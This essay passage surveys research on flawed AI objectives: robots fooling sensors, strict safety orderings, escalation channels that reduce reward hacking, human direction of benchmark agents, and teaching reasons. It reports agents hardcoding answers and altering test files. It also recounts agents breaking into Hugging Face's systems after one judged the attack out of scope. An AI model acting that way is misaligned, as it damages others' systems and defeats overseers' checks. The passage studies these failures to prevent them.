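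rise in sensor reading = pieces delivered + pieces hidden or undelivered.

If a hard limit allows at most K pieces to end up hidden or undelivered, the number delivered is at least the rise in the sensor reading minus K. With K = 0, the reading can't rise by more than the number of pieces delivered. The robot could still satisfy the limit by doing nothing, so the limit doesn't ensure a clean floor.

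Osei derived this guarantee but did not test a hard limit. The experiments used the fixed penalty, which works because the robot gains 1 point from the sensor for covering a piece of dirt and loses 2. If the sensor gave 3 points per cell, the robot would again gain points by covering dirt. The penalty may not be the only reason the second robot behaved better, because that robot also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, those demonstrations dropped out of the training data and the robot drifted back towards its old behaviour.

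The paper's check of the equation also gives a rise of 2 in the first robot's reading, but the final reading of 23 is 3 above the starting value of 20. A third piece of dirt that the robot picked up and never delivered would explain the difference. In any case, the equation holds only because Osei knew every way to fool the sensor, and a designer who has overlooked a loophole cannot write a limit that covers it.

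When several rules matter, a designer can put them in strict order. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks four safety objectives, including preserving people's access to the off switch and communicating truthfully, above task utility. The system compares options by task utility only when they are equally good on every safety objective, so no amount of task utility can compensate for disabling the switch. The paper also proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, since a system can obey every order to stop and still do harm when nobody gives that order.

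Under a strict order, the system must reject a plan that would save a thousand lives if the plan raises the chance of damaging the off switch by even one in a billion. Designers can avoid this by ignoring risks below some threshold, but then they have to choose the threshold, and many small risks can add up.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct sets similar priorities. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task if they could complete it only by getting around the rules. When Microsoft published the draft in September 2026, it had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. A written ranking is weaker than a limit in software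 because its effect depends on how well training instils it. Agents under performance targets have often broken ethical rules, even though they could later recognise them as such.

### Reporting a faulty objective

A rule against cheating leaves an agent with few options if its test is broken and no correct answer can pass. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks. The agents looked for ways around the faults instead of reporting them, and eventually broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns that contributed.

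Gomez tested whether a way to report such faults would reduce cheating. Agents from eight AI models worked on nine hard programming problems whose tests were defective, for example because they rejected some valid solutions. The agents had a tool for reporting problems to an independent authority, a written policy against reward hacking, both, or neither. Each model tried each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition. A fifth condition added only a brief instruction not to cheat. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent wrote fixed answers into its program or altered the test files.

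| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | 23.6% |
| Brief instruction only | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Written policy only | 9.7% |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% |

The policy reduced hacking more than the tool did, but the two together worked best. If each had prevented its share of the hacks independently, the combined hacking rate would have been about 6 per cent, so the tool still helped agents that already had the policy. Reporting a fault did not generally mean giving up on the problem, since agents with both solved 52.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 50.6 per cent for agents with neither, a difference small enough to be chance.

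Six of the eight models stopped cheating under the combined condition, and all the remaining hacks came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more than usual when it had only the tool or only the policy. Of the 19 remaining hacks, 15 altered the test files, which developers could partly prevent by making those files impossible to edit.

The reports also help people to repair the objective, though someone still has to read them and correct the tests. Gomez compared the reports with monitoring, in which another model checks an agent's visible reasoning and code comments for signs of a fault. The reports increased by 10.1 percentage points the share of runs in which a defect was discovered. Concerns raised in the reports matched a real defect 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 85.8 per cent for monitoring.

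The rates do not describe agents in general. Gomez included only models that cheated in at least 8 per cent of the initial runs, which excluded six others. The study also used only nine problems, and the cheating rate without a tool or policy ranged from 2.5 to 77.5 per cent across them. Every problem had a fault that an agent could discover by working on it. An agent is less likely to report an omission that no test result reveals, such as a courier formula with no term for drivers' rest.

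### How much direction people give

People can also correct an objective by giving more detail about what they want. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, studied this at Meta with agents that create benchmarks for other AI systems. Each agent writes ten tasks, other models try to solve them, and the agent revises the tasks over ten rounds. It aims for low scores because a test that every model passes cannot distinguish strong models from weak ones.

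A low solver score is an easy proxy to exploit, since impossible tasks would produce the lowest scores. The researchers therefore required the agent's own reference solution to score at least 0.9 and had AI judges check whether the tasks were correct, feasible and useful. They also tested the tasks on models whose scores the agent never saw, in case it had found weaknesses specific to the original solvers.

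The task in Rebuttal Bench, one of the benchmarks, is to judge whether a scientific paper's authors have resolved a reviewer's criticism. The table shows average scores on the best accepted version, and lower scores are better. Muse Spark 1.1 was one of the models the agent could use for feedback, and the other two were not.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
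| None (the agent chose its own subject) | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

A single sentence specifying what to measure made little difference to two of the three models, while detailed direction made the benchmark much harder for all of them. With only the sentence, the agent still had to decide how to measure it, and in this experiment that decision mattered more than the choice of what to measure.

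The detailed instructions came with selected source material, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better instructions from the effect of better sources. The run with no direction also produced a different benchmark, which makes the first row a rough comparison. Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the benchmark's quality, so its weaknesses could have affected every stage. The lower scores on the two outside models make it less likely that the agent simply exploited weaknesses specific to Muse Spark.

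Human guidance during the run also helped. For a benchmark about hidden bugs in AI training code, the researchers let the agent finish five rounds, then continued the same run once with human guidance and once without. The guided run produced a harder benchmark.

Li and colleagues at Meta also built HackBench, which tests whether research agents can locate reward hacks, and found that current agents could not locate them well enough. It is therefore risky to rely on an agent to find the faults in its own objective, even if it has a good way to report them.

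### Teaching reasons instead of cases

More detailed directions still can't cover every situation. Someone who understands why a rule exists can often apply it to a case its author never considered, and developers have tried to give models a similar ability.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers trained a model to give people advice about ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved in fictional dilemmas. Its rate of misbehaviour fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AIs that behaved well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how the model should act and why.

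Training on examples that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. The model had learned to do well on a particular kind of case, much as a coding agent can pass its visible tests without writing a sound program. A good score on one set of dilemmas, including the near-zero result, is therefore weak evidence about a model's behaviour elsewhere. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

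Teaching reasons also corrects a different problem from the other methods. It may help a model fill gaps in an instruction, but it does not repair a scoring function that still rewards the wrong result. If later training rewards the model for passing faulty tests, it can work against what the model has learned about why cheating is wrong.

### Narrower systems and simpler metrics

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu proposes giving each system less to get right by confining models to clearly defined domains, such as legal work, and training them on simpler metrics that are harder to game. He blames recent security breaches on the relentless optimisation of imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that the attack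 was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

Acemoglu suspects that the usual way of training makes this worse. Developers repeatedly adjust one large model to do well on many specific tasks, and each adjustment may distort its behaviour on the others. He calls the result "distorted intelligence", and he acknowledges that nobody can be sure of the explanation because the models are so complex. The experiments on teaching reasons give some evidence that training on one task affects others, but there the effect was beneficial. Separating the domains could therefore block useful influences as well as harmful ones.

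Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, objects that such walls would prevent people from discovering new uses for AI and leave experimentation to a few organisations. Gans, also an economist, thinks society can learn to deal with faulty AI after problems appear, as it does with faulty people. This approach is reasonable for mistakes that someone notices quickly and can reverse, but it offers less protection when an agent does something nobody can undo, such as breaking into another company's systems.

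Restricting a system to a narrow domain can make faults easier to find, because a legal model needs fewer tests than a general-purpose one. It also limits what an error can affect. But a narrow system can still have the wrong objective. The algorithm that ranked patients for extra care did only that job, and its target, medical costs, was simple and hard for the algorithm to manipulate, but costs were a poor proxy for illness.
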